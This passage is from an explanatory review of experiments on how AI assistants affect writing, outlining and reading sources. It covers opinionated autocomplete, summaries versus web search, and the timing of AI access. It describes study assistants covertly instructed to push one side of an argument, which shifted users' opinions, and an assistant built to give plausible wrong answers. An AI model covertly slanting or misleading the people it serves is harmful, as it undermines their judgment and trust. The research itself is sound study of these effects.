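The mixture of models from four companies was statistically indistinguishable from the students. Several newer models also did much better alone than the original GPT-4, which scored 0.59, but the reasoning model o3-mini scored only 0.50 because it repeatedly proposed desk organisers. Asking a model to make its ideas bolder backfired because many of the revised products involved scents.

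The last row of the table most closely resembles many people asking the same question separately, and it has by far the lowest score. Real users would mention their own circumstances, which should make the answers more varied. Analysts who all type "suggest an alternative to a flat congestion charge" will probably get much the same suggestion, but one who first describes a local problem, such as night-shift nurses who have no bus home, is more likely to get a different one.

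## Laboratory experiments on outlining and starting a draft

To turn a list of options into a brief, someone has to decide what the brief will argue, which evidence to use, and how to order it so that each point prepares for the next. Many writers make these decisions in an outline.

### What an AI outline decides

Suppose the transport analyst uploads the seven documents, asks an assistant for an outline and gets five headings.

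| Heading in the AI's outline | What the heading settles |
|---|---|
| 1. Recommendation: a flat daily charge | The brief will argue for charging, and won't consider a charge that varies by time of day |
| 2. Less traffic and no harm to shops elsewhere | The evaluation from the other city is the main evidence |
| 3. Expected revenue | One consultant's assumption about exempt vehicles is correct |
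| 4. Cleaner air | Air quality is a further benefit, not the main reason for the charge |
| 5. Handling opposition from retailers and residents | The retailers' lost sales are a problem of public relations, not evidence about what a charge does |

The same documents could support a very different outline, which opens with the conflict between the survey and the evaluation and ends by recommending a six-month trial. An analyst who edits the AI's version will probably notice a heading they disagree with, but is less likely to notice that the second revenue forecast is missing, because nothing in the outline refers to it.

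However, an outline is only a plan, and Flower and Hayes found that writers keep planning as they write. An analyst who writes section 2 without help may reread the survey, notice the conflict and change the recommendation.

Outlining has been studied less than brainstorming or synthesis, and there seem to be no experiments in which people get only an outline from an AI and then write the text themselves. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which the AI supplied sentences or whole drafts, so applying it to outlines is an inference.

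One reason for the gap may be that laboratory writing tasks are very short. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, had 24 students write at least 300 words on whether students should choose courses that interest them over courses likely to lead to jobs. Eight worked alone, eight could send a chatbot up to three prompts, and eight could send as many as they liked. The revision histories showed little outlining in any group, and students used few of their prompts to ask about structure. They may have planned in their heads, and an essay this short doesn't need much planning.

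In *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), students who mainly wanted to learn said they let AI help with structure during planning but kept the argument and interpretation for themselves. That division would be hard to maintain in a policy brief. Placing a retailers' survey under "opposition", for example, is a decision about structure, but it also signals how seriously readers should take the survey.

### Time spent brainstorming, drafting and editing

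In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) measured how ChatGPT changed the way people divided their time. They recruited 444 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, for two writing tasks, such as a press release or a short report. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT for the second task. This group took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and got better grades from professionals who didn't know which texts had involved ChatGPT.

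Without ChatGPT, people said they spent about 25% of their time brainstorming, 50% writing a rough draft and 25% editing. With it, the share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. A rough calculation from averages suggests that people with ChatGPT probably spent fewer minutes on ideas, although Noy and Zhang describe the change as a shift towards generating ideas and editing. People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes, so they brainstormed for almost 7. To brainstorm for as long in a 17-minute task, people with ChatGPT would have needed 40% of their time, and since editing took more than half, they would have had less than 10% left for drafting.

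The editing figure is also doubtful. More than half of 17 minutes is over 8.5 minutes, but copies of each text saved every minute show that people were active for only about 3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block. They may have counted reading ChatGPT's answer as editing, or misjudged how long they had spent.

In Noy and Zhang's working paper, 68% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first output unedited. In a later version, the figure was 33%, and another 53% said they had edited the text before submitting it. Most of the editing Noy and Zhang examined was superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or rearranging a sentence, so few people seem to have reconsidered the structure.

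This didn't lower their grades, since unedited ChatGPT output scored as well as the work its users submitted. But each task fitted into a short prompt and required no knowledge of a particular organisation. The analyst's brief depends on seven documents and on what the city has already tried, so a generic structure would probably do worse there.

### Writing in response to suggestions

The text an AI offers can also influence which side a writer takes. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. For the others, a version of GPT-3 suggested a continuation whenever they paused, following hidden instructions to argue either for or against social media.

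People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Some may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, since the effect was larger among people who wrote quickly. But the effect was still clear among those who took four to six minutes, and people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves.

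Participants' opinions shifted too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The effects were small (*d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), and a survey in the same session can't show whether they last. Few participants noticed the slant, and even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

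Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, investigated how this influence works. They had 19 people write on the same topic with a similar assistant, then replayed each session and asked the writers what they had been thinking. Writers often stopped mid-thought to read a suggestion. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than working out what they wanted to say. If they accepted it, they adapted it with their own wording and experiences but usually kept its main idea. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing.

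One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions critical of it because they "weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then argued against it, so the assistant had still chosen their topic. Most felt in control throughout because they could delete anything they disliked, but they could not choose among ideas the assistant never showed them.

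Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5% of their time, partly because they had to read and judge the suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, multiplied the odds that a writer would cover it by 3.97. Even in the text people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, these figures correspond to about 50% and 29%:

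$$\frac{0.25 \times 3.97}{1 + 0.25 \times 3.97} \approx 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.25 \times 1.65}{1 + 0.25 \times 1.65} \approx 0.29$$

(The 0.25 is the odds that correspond to 20%, or 0.20 divided by 0.80.)

These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence. It continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness was more likely to see a suggestion about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those with the favourable one wrote more about staying connected. The assistants clearly changed what people wrote about, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

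Asking a chatbot for an outline differs from this in two ways. The analyst decides when to ask, and so can write down a position first. Six of the eight students with unlimited access in Christenson and colleagues' study started their essays before sending a prompt, though this is too small a sample to show much about what is typical. An outline also covers the whole argument at once, so an analyst who asks for one too early may adopt more than a single point from it. Bhat and colleagues caution that their assistant was deliberately opinionated and interrupted often, and that reactive writing may be less common with chat-based planning tools.

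People's sense of ownership may depend on who writes first. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of an argumentative essay when ChatGPT wrote the content than when they wrote it themselves and used ChatGPT to polish it. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) reports that writers who care most about content see the ideas they have while planning as their main contribution, and look for AI help with other parts. These writers might dislike an AI outline more than AI wording.

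### Changes in stance and meaning

In a newer experiment, reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o mini to use however they liked, and did not instruct the model to take a side. Of these 55, 28 used it lightly, for information or advice or to write less than 40% of the text, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

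Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than essays written without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote without AI. Light users' essays and ratings resembled those of the group without AI.

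Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the AI's essays failed to express what people really thought. That may be right, but people chose how much to use the AI. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more likely both to let a chatbot write the essay and to accept a neutral answer. Also, only 27 people used the AI heavily, and another language model judged which side each essay took.

Abdulhai and colleagues then tested whether writing the first draft oneself prevents these changes. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised using an expert's comments. Three AI models revised the same first drafts using the same comments. The models' revisions changed the essays much more than the students' revisions did, and all in much the same direction, even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections or minimal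 edits.

The measure compared embeddings of the texts, which reflect style as well as meaning, so the models' more formal prose could account for part of the movement. But some changes clearly affected the argument. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model asked to correct the grammar wrote instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason. An analyst who has planned and drafted a brief alone should therefore still reread the recommendation after an assistant tidies it up.

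### When people outline and the AI drafts

Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, came closest to testing outlines directly. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story without AI, then another on a second day with ChatGPT 3.5, using it in one of three randomly assigned ways. One group came up with the idea and outline alone, then had ChatGPT draft and edit the story. Another left every stage to ChatGPT and could only accept or reject its output. A third worked with ChatGPT at every stage.

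Apart from the third group, who shared the work throughout, the experiment covered three of four possible combinations:

| | Person writes the text | AI writes the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Person makes the outline** | Everyone, on the first day | The outline-first group |
| **AI makes the outline** | Nobody | The accept-or-reject group |

The empty combination is the one in which the analyst asks for an outline and fills it in.

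Raters scored the stories from 1 to 7. Stories from the accept-or-reject group averaged 0.34 points lower than those from the outline-first group and 0.32 points lower than those from the group who shared the work. The accept-or-reject group's stories were less interesting and less coherent, but not clearly less original. One student in that group felt "super removed from the content of the story". The stronger writers were hurt most because they had little chance to use their skill.

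The outline-first group and the group who shared the work did not differ significantly in quality, so the experiment supports taking part in the planning but doesn't show that people need to do it alone. Students who outlined alone spent longer on their outlines, but their total time was not reliably different from that of the other groups. Su and colleagues, and Kewenig and colleagues, have since tested tools that prompt writers to do part of this planning by stating a position or setting goals before the AI writes a draft.

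It is hard to say how much of the difference in quality came from the outlines, because the outline-first students also thought of their own ideas, and a good idea might have made a story more interesting even with a poor outline. The accept-or-reject rule was stricter than ordinary office practice, where an analyst can rewrite any heading. Current models write much better fiction than ChatGPT 3.5 did, so leaving everything to the AI may now reduce quality less, at least for short stories.

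## Laboratory experiments on reading and synthesising sources

Before the transport analyst can plan the brief, someone has to read the seven documents and work out what they show together. An AI assistant can summarise them in seconds, and an analyst who relies on the summary can skip most of the reading. Researchers have studied whether people understand less as a result, mostly by comparing AI assistants with web search.

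### The steps of synthesis

Synthesis takes at least five steps. People often return to an earlier one, for example when they start writing a recommendation and realise they have misunderstood a survey.

| Step | What the analyst does | What remains to do after an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Finds the passages that matter | Nothing, unless the analyst opens the documents to see what the AI left out |
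| Judge reliability | Checks who answered the retailers' survey and how the evaluation measured harm to shops | Judge the AI's description of each document |
| Compare | Notices that the survey reports lost sales and the evaluation does not | Read whatever comparison the AI included |
| Reconcile | Works out why they differ, perhaps because shop owners answered from memory | Explain the conflict, if the summary mentions it |
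| Conclude | Decides what to recommend | Make the same decision with less to base it on |

The AI does all the selecting, and the analyst can't tell from the summary what was left out. The summary also makes reliability harder to judge. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* that an AI's answer offers fewer clues than a page of search results, which shows who published each source and where sources disagree. References may not solve this problem. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, cite a study by Li and Aral in which references made people trust an AI's answers more, even when the references were wrong or invented.

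How much comparing and reconciling is left to the analyst depends on what they ask for. If they ask where the documents conflict, they still have to explain the conflict. If they ask for a summary, they may get "Evidence on the effect on shops is mixed", which is true but gives them little reason to look further.

In most of these experiments, people also had to find their sources on the web. The analyst already has the documents, so the results only partly apply to the brief.

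### Advice written after a summary or a search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, including their experiment on giving advice. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several of them. In the first, 1,104 people recruited through Prolific used ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, so that they could advise an imaginary friend.

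Across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice based on AI as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

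People may have learned less because the summary gave them a finished account instead of leaving them to assemble one themselves. They may also have learned less because they didn't read the original sources, or because they spent less time on the subject. Melumad and Yun partly narrowed down these explanations. In their second experiment, 1,979 people typed a single query and all received the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary. The gap remained, so worse facts from ChatGPT can't be the only explanation. In another experiment, both groups used Google, but one learned from its "AI Overview" summaries instead of ordinary search results.

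People still reported shallower knowledge when the researchers added live web links to the AI's answers. In an article for ScienceAlert, Melumad explained that people who had received a summary were not motivated to open the original sources.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, object that the gardening task used in this research had low stakes and did not necessarily require people to weigh conflicting sources. They also point out that participants rated their own learning, and that what participants already knew about gardening may have affected the advice they gave.

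The last objection is the weakest, because the groups were large and randomly assigned. The low stakes are a bigger problem. Hedrih reports that the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to participants personally, but their pay still didn't depend on the quality of their advice. They therefore had less reason to open the documents than an analyst who expects questions from a councillor.

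The independent ratings of the advice only partly resolve the objection to self-rated learning. They show that the advice was worse, but people who felt less invested may have written less than they knew. A factual test would have distinguished poor knowledge from low effort.

Melumad and Yun's results also may not apply to every kind of learning. Møller and colleagues cite two studies, with participants in the US and the UK, in which people gained about as much political knowledge from chatbots as from Google. People may absorb political facts from a summary more easily than they learn how to do something, such as plant a garden. The studies also measured learning differently, which could explain the disagreement.

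Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* attributes the danger to passive use of AI, not to AI itself. That is plausible, but the researchers in the experiments it describes compared an AI with a search engine. To test this, they would have had to assign some people to use the same AI more actively.

An earlier experiment with students had similar results. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to use ChatGPT 3.5 or Google to research nanoparticles in sunscreen and justify a recommendation. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but their reasoning was weaker. A summary from the Technical University of Munich, also titled *Cognitive Ease at a cost*, warns that AI may hinder the development of reasoning skills. The experiment can't show an effect on skill development, because the students did only one research task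 of about 20 minutes.

### When the assistant is wrong

Spatharioti and colleagues gave people questions with correct answers, so they could measure accuracy directly. They recruited 90 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant compared five pairs of cars for an imaginary delivery business and chose the one with more cargo space for its length. About half used an ordinary search engine, and the others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5 that gave direct answers without links.

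On average, people took 1.6 minutes per task with the AI and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. They also enjoyed the AI more, rating the experience 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1. On the first four tasks, they chose correctly about 95% of the time with the AI and 92% with the search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the fifth task, GPT-3.5 often gave the wrong cargo space for one car because it mixed up the figures for seats up and seats down. On this task, 93% of the search-engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI users. Yet the two groups rated their tools as nearly equally reliable.

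All 51 AI users chose the car that the AI's answers favoured. Thirty of them asked only one question, and 23 of those got a wrong answer. All 11 who asked at least four questions got accurate information and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again, so the people who asked more questions never saw the mistake, and their correct choices don't show that careful people caught it.

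A second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3, tested whether a warning would help. Some participants saw measurements in red when the model had assigned them a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult task, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also marked high-confidence numbers in green. Many participants who saw a warning asked a follow-up question. However, the researchers had set up the tool so that follow-up questions would usually get correct figures, and an ordinary assistant may repeat its mistake when asked again.

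Current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5, but people still seem willing to believe the mistakes that remain. Møller and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash in an experiment with 917 people from Prolific, who answered questions about short YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, and others also had an assistant that could answer questions about them. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible but wrong answers in the third.

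The researchers recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes, the approximate share of correct answers was:

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 20% |

People who skipped the relevant part did much better with a helpful AI and much worse with a deceptive one. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not they had an AI.

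This is fairly direct evidence that leaving a source unopened makes people vulnerable to an AI's mistakes. It probably overstates how much opening the source would help, because people chose whether to watch the videos. Those who did may have been more careful anyway, and some may never have asked the AI. The answer to each question was also in a single video, so people could catch an error by finding one fact, but the analyst would have to understand several documents to discover that a summary gives too little weight to the retailers' survey.

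### Eight days with ChatGPT or Google

Mittal and colleagues tested people's knowledge instead of asking how much they had learned. In their experiment on nutrition and meal planning, adults recruited through Prolific used ChatGPT or Google for at least ten minutes a day, then described in a diary how they had found information. The Google users turned off AI summaries by adding "-ai" to every search.

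In the final test, the ChatGPT group averaged 11.6 out of a possible 17 points and the Google group 12.9. Using the standard deviations in the paper, the difference is moderate:

$$d = \frac{12.86 - 11.62}{2.25} \approx 0.55$$

But the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage for ChatGPT to an advantage of almost three points for Google. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.069, which matches a one-sided test, used to test only for an advantage for Google. A two-sided test would give about 0.14.

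Each group started with 40 people, but only 14 ChatGPT users and 21 Google users finished, partly because the researchers removed some for poor diary entries. The people who finished may therefore have differed between the groups, despite the random assignment.

The groups differed most on a question about reading a nutrition label, which the researchers had also asked at the start. The share of Google users who answered correctly rose from 62% to 95%, while the share of ChatGPT users fell from 64% to 57%, a drop of one person. The ChatGPT users seem to have missed learning that the Google users gained. The Google users also did better on a question comparing animal and plant protein (57% correct against 21%). But the researchers compared the groups on nine multiple-choice questions, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

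Some ChatGPT users complained in their diaries that they had seen no pictures of real labels, which may explain the label result. If so, an assistant that showed examples might have taught them just as well, even if it still did all the selecting.

The diaries also show which parts of synthesis people did:

| What people described | ChatGPT entries | Google entries |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
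| Browsing without a specific question | 9% | 44% |
| Choosing information by its credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Checking information against another source | 3% | 19% |
| Taking away facts or general principles | 66% | 97% |
| Taking away something ready-made, such as a meal plan | 47% | 6% |
| Finishing satisfied | 88% | 89% |

Mittal and colleagues caution against treating these numbers as precise measurements, since people may not have written down everything they did. The 98 ChatGPT entries also came from just 14 people, one of whom accounted for two of the three checks against another source. But the differences in browsing and judging credibility are large, and they make sense because Google users had to choose which pages to open, while ChatGPT users usually got one answer. Even the Google users described checking another source in only about a fifth of their entries.

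Some ChatGPT users asked about general principles and got a meal plan. The plan helps them decide what to eat but leaves them less prepared to plan their own meals. Mittal and colleagues do not claim that any of these habits caused the lower scores.

AI use may not narrow people's reading outside an experiment. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied ordinary web browsing and found that AI use was associated with exploring more of the web, although curious people may do more of both. Participants in Mittal's experiment also had to use one assigned tool for their daily task, whereas people normally switch between a chatbot and a search engine.

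### How much people hand over, and what

Poquet, Nanduri and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Cognitive Offloading in LLM-mediated Synthesis Writing*, studied a task closer to the analyst's. They gave 97 university students two academic texts with opposing views on predictive modelling in education and asked them to write an essay combining the two. The students could use a chatbot as much as they liked. Twelve didn't use it, and the others sent 564 prompts in total.

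The researchers first grouped students by their number of prompts and their score on a test of prior knowledge. Groups that prompted more wrote less of their essays themselves. The largest group, 51 students with high prior knowledge, averaged 2.4 prompts and wrote about 80% of their essays themselves. Seven heavy users averaged 25 prompts and wrote 2%.

They then grouped the same students by what they had asked for. They labelled each prompt as active or passive, depending on whether the student had directed the work, and as concerning either a detail or a whole text. "What does the assumption mean in text A?" is active and local. "Write me a 300-word synthesis" is passive and global. This produced five groups:

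| Group | Students | Average prompts | Active prompts | Share of essay written by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| No AI use | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

The "full offloaders" rarely directed the AI's work, and nearly all their prompts concerned whole texts. Yet they sent fewer than half as many prompts as the "strategic" group and wrote much more of their essays themselves. Researchers who count only prompts or copied sentences would therefore consider these students more independent and miss how much of the synthesis they left to the AI.

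"Strategic" may be too generous a name for the third group. Its members asked for particular structures and changes more often, but 64% of their prompts were still passive and the AI wrote most of their essays. The percentages are also rough. The researchers identified copied text by matching sequences of words, so an AI sentence that a student had thoroughly reworded would count as the student's own. An experienced researcher's labels for the prompts agreed only moderately well with those from AI models.

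The groups did not differ significantly in reported mental effort, however the researchers formed them. This contrasts with Lee and colleagues' survey, in which workers usually said that synthesis took less effort with AI. Some of Poquet's groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large difference. Students who found the texts hard may also have asked for more help, which could have hidden any effort the AI saved them.

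Poquet and colleagues did not measure what the students learned or how good their essays were, so their study doesn't show whether asking for clarification is better than asking for a whole synthesis, although there are good reasons to expect that it is.

### The summary, the unread sources or the lost time

Melumad and Yun came closest to isolating the effect of the summary, because they gave both groups the same information and changed only its form. But a summary is also quicker to read and gives people less reason to open the sources, so they could learn less even if the summary itself does no harm.

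Adding links showed that people don't necessarily read available sources. To test whether reading the sources would remove the harm, researchers would have to make some people read them as well as the summary. Møller and colleagues recorded who watched the videos, which is useful evidence on catching errors, but they didn't decide who watched.

Saving time doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the car experiment, people with the AI worked about twice as fast and chose just as well when its answers were correct. But they only had to pick a car, and nobody tested what they remembered about the cars. Mittal and colleagues set a minimum time for both groups but didn't equalise their total time. Zhi and colleagues have since controlled both how much time people had to work with seven documents and when they could use the AI.

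An experiment that separated all three explanations, which none of these studies ran, would give everyone the same documents and the same amount of time. The researchers would give a summary to some people and not others, and require half of each group to read the documents in full. If people who read both the documents and the summary understood the conflicts as well as those who read only the documents, the summary itself would not be the problem.

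It is also unclear how well the results apply to office workers. Stadler's and Poquet's participants were university students. Spatharioti, Mittal and Møller recruited adults through websites for paid tasks or research. Many of these adults may have had jobs, but they weren't doing their own work in the experiments. An analyst who has read many retailers' surveys may notice at once that a summary of one omits who answered it, while a new recruit may not know to ask.

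## Experiments that change when and how the AI joins the work

Usage logs don't show whether an analyst asked for help before opening the seven documents or after deciding what to recommend. Some researchers have tested whether this matters by varying access timing, the point in a task at which the AI becomes available. Others have tried productive friction, which means deliberately making an AI tool take more effort to use so that people think before or while they delegate.

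### Ten or thirty minutes with seven documents

Zhi and colleagues gave 393 people recruited through Prolific a task much like the transport analyst's. Participants played city council members considering a proposal from a company that had contaminated the local water. The company offered a way to deal with the contamination, on condition that the city drop its lawsuits and future claims. Participants had to write an essay saying whether to accept and why, using seven conflicting documents of varying trustworthiness. These included a leaked estimate of clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

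About half of the participants had 10 minutes and the others had 30. In a pilot without a time limit, people took 20 minutes on average. The researchers also randomly varied when people could use a GPT-4o chatbot with access to all seven documents.

Essays earned a point for each valid argument on a prepared list, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. An AI model graded the essays, and its scores agreed fairly well with a researcher's on a sample of 100.

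| When people had the AI | Score after 10 minutes | Score after 30 minutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

Among people given 10 minutes, the two groups that had the AI from the start scored highest. Both did significantly better than the group with late access, but neither did significantly better than people without AI. This is good evidence that early access is better than late access under time pressure, but only weak evidence that it is better than having no AI. The late group had the chatbot for just over three minutes at the end, and 38% of its members said they made little or no use of it.

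With 30 minutes, the order reversed. However, no two groups' essay scores differed statistically significantly. The abstract says access from the start "impaired" performance, but the results section more accurately calls the lower scores a trend.

The last column of the table contains firmer evidence. The effect of access timing clearly depended on how much time people had (*p* < 0.001). The longer limit was worth three or four points to people who started alone, but only about one point to people who started with the AI. A rough calculation also suggests that the 30-minute difference is probably real. The two groups that started alone scored higher on average than the two that started with the AI by

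$$\frac{5.77+5.76}{2}-\frac{4.71+4.51}{2}\approx 1.2$$

This difference is almost three times its standard error of about 0.4. But the paper doesn't report this comparison, and combining groups after seeing their scores can make a difference look more certain than it is.

The scoring also rewards people for including many arguments rather than for weighing them well, so an essay with five minor points would score higher than one with only the two points that should decide the question.

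### Memory and self-assessment

After the task, people summarised the main idea of each of the seven documents from memory. When the task lasted 30 minutes, those without AI recalled an average of 2.99 main ideas, compared with 2.56 for those with late access, 2.23 for early access and 2.03 for continuous access. Only the difference between no AI and continuous access was statistically significant. When the task lasted 10 minutes, every group recalled about two.

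People with continuous access for 30 minutes were also worse at judging which sources to trust, rating 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without AI. The timing of access made little difference to how well people could tell true statements about the documents from false ones, so early AI users had not simply failed to understand the material.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the access groups. People may not have noticed the AI's effect, just as they often misjudge how much of a piece of work was their own. Or some may have described their usual habits instead of what they had just done, because the researchers adapted the questions from a scale with general statements such as "I examine the logical strength of the underlying reason in an argument".

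### Why starting with the AI may hold people back

At most 15% of participants in any group pasted the chatbot's text into their essays. Participants with early access mainly used it to check or summarise the documents.

In 30 minutes, the chatbot gave people with continuous access an average of 6.7 valid arguments, but their essays contained only 4.4. People without AI found 5.1 on their own. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early answers anchored people, who settled on a direction and stopped exploring. Consistent with this, people with continuous access opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, and people without AI opened 3.6. But those with access may also have felt less need to reopen a document when they could ask the chatbot about it.

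The researchers also counted arguments that appeared in a person's essay but not in the chatbot's answers. With the longer limit, this number was about two higher among people who started alone and barely higher among people who started with the AI. This result is less convincing than it looks because people without a chatbot had no answers to overlap with, so all their arguments counted. Someone with continuous access got no credit for an argument they thought of independently if the chatbot had also mentioned it.

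The most useful comparison is between early and late access when participants had 30 minutes, because both groups had the AI for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, and only the order differed. The group that got the AI late scored 1.26 points higher, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Late access also made essays more balanced. On average, people who worked alone for 30 minutes included 4.4 more arguments on one side than on the other. The late group wrote about as many arguments in total, but the gap was 3.4. Eight people in this group had argued only against the proposal before the chatbot became available, and they then added about two arguments each in its favour. One finished the essay, asked the chatbot for pros and cons, and then added a point about financial relief for the city. The transport analyst could similarly write a recommendation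 and then ask the chatbot for the best case against it.

*Timing Matters* (Qin et al., 2025) provides similar evidence from creative writing. It compared writers who had an AI throughout the task with writers who had it only for the second half. According to Su and colleagues, the writers who first came up with ideas alone had more original ideas and more confidence in their creativity. They also had the AI for less time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting alone from that of using the AI less.

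### Unlocking the AI by taking a position

A fixed delay holds up people who already know what they want to argue, and people with no ideas may just wait for it to end. Su and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by making access to the AI depend on what people had written. They had 398 people write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of two sources in favour and two against.

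| Group | People | Help while writing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 99 | None |
| Ordinary chatbot | 98 | Wrote text on request from the start |
| Engagement unlock | 107 | Offered guidance, then also wrote text once the essay contained a position and a reason |
| Time-matched unlock | 94 | Offered guidance, then also wrote text from a time copied from someone in the engagement group |

The time-matched group was meant to show whether the delay alone caused any benefit. If someone in the engagement group unlocked the text generator after 12 minutes, a matched person also got it then, whatever they had written. If both groups did equally well, there would be little reason to require people to write a position first.

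But the researchers recruited the time-matched group later and separately. They randomly assigned people only to the other three groups, so the time-matched participants may have differed from the start. Thirty-four of the 94 time-matched participants also did not receive the text generator before submitting their essays. Twelve finished before it unlocked, eight had been matched with someone who never unlocked it, and a software fault stopped it from reaching the other 14. Among the 60 who did receive it, 22 had already written a position and a reason, while 16 had written nothing.

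After writing, everyone judged eight short AI-written passages about the same sources, this time without AI help. Four of the passages misreported evidence or drew an unjustified conclusion.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engagement unlock | Time-matched unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Prompts sent | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay copied from the AI | 47% | 27% | 25% |
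| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Flawed passages fully diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |

People in the engagement group spent longer writing and copied less from the AI than people in the ordinary chatbot group, but then judged the passages faster. Both groups took almost the same total time, about 45 minutes. Su and colleagues suggest that the engagement group did more of their thinking early, so they understood the sources better when they judged the passages.

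The evidence that they judged them *better* is weak. When people in the engagement group noticed a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot group. But these percentages exclude the flaws people missed. Across all the flawed passages, the differences in the last row of the table were not significant, and every group in the table correctly diagnosed fewer than half.

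The engagement group's assistant also had a guidance mode, which the ordinary chatbot lacked, and more than 80% of the group's prompts went to it. Only 46 of the 98 people who unlocked the text generator used it. The difference between these groups may therefore come as much from the guidance as from thinking first.

Su and colleagues report no grades for the essays, so we don't know which group wrote the best ones. Essays from the engagement group contained fewer counterclaims than those from the ordinary chatbot group, which may be a drawback of asking people to take a position early. An analyst who has just committed to a flat daily charge may use the assistant to defend it rather than to look for its flaws.

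The content of the essays was about equally varied in all four groups, but 100 essays that the AI wrote by itself were much more alike. The ordinary chatbot therefore caused no visible homogenisation here that the delay could have prevented.

### Asking people to plan before the AI drafts

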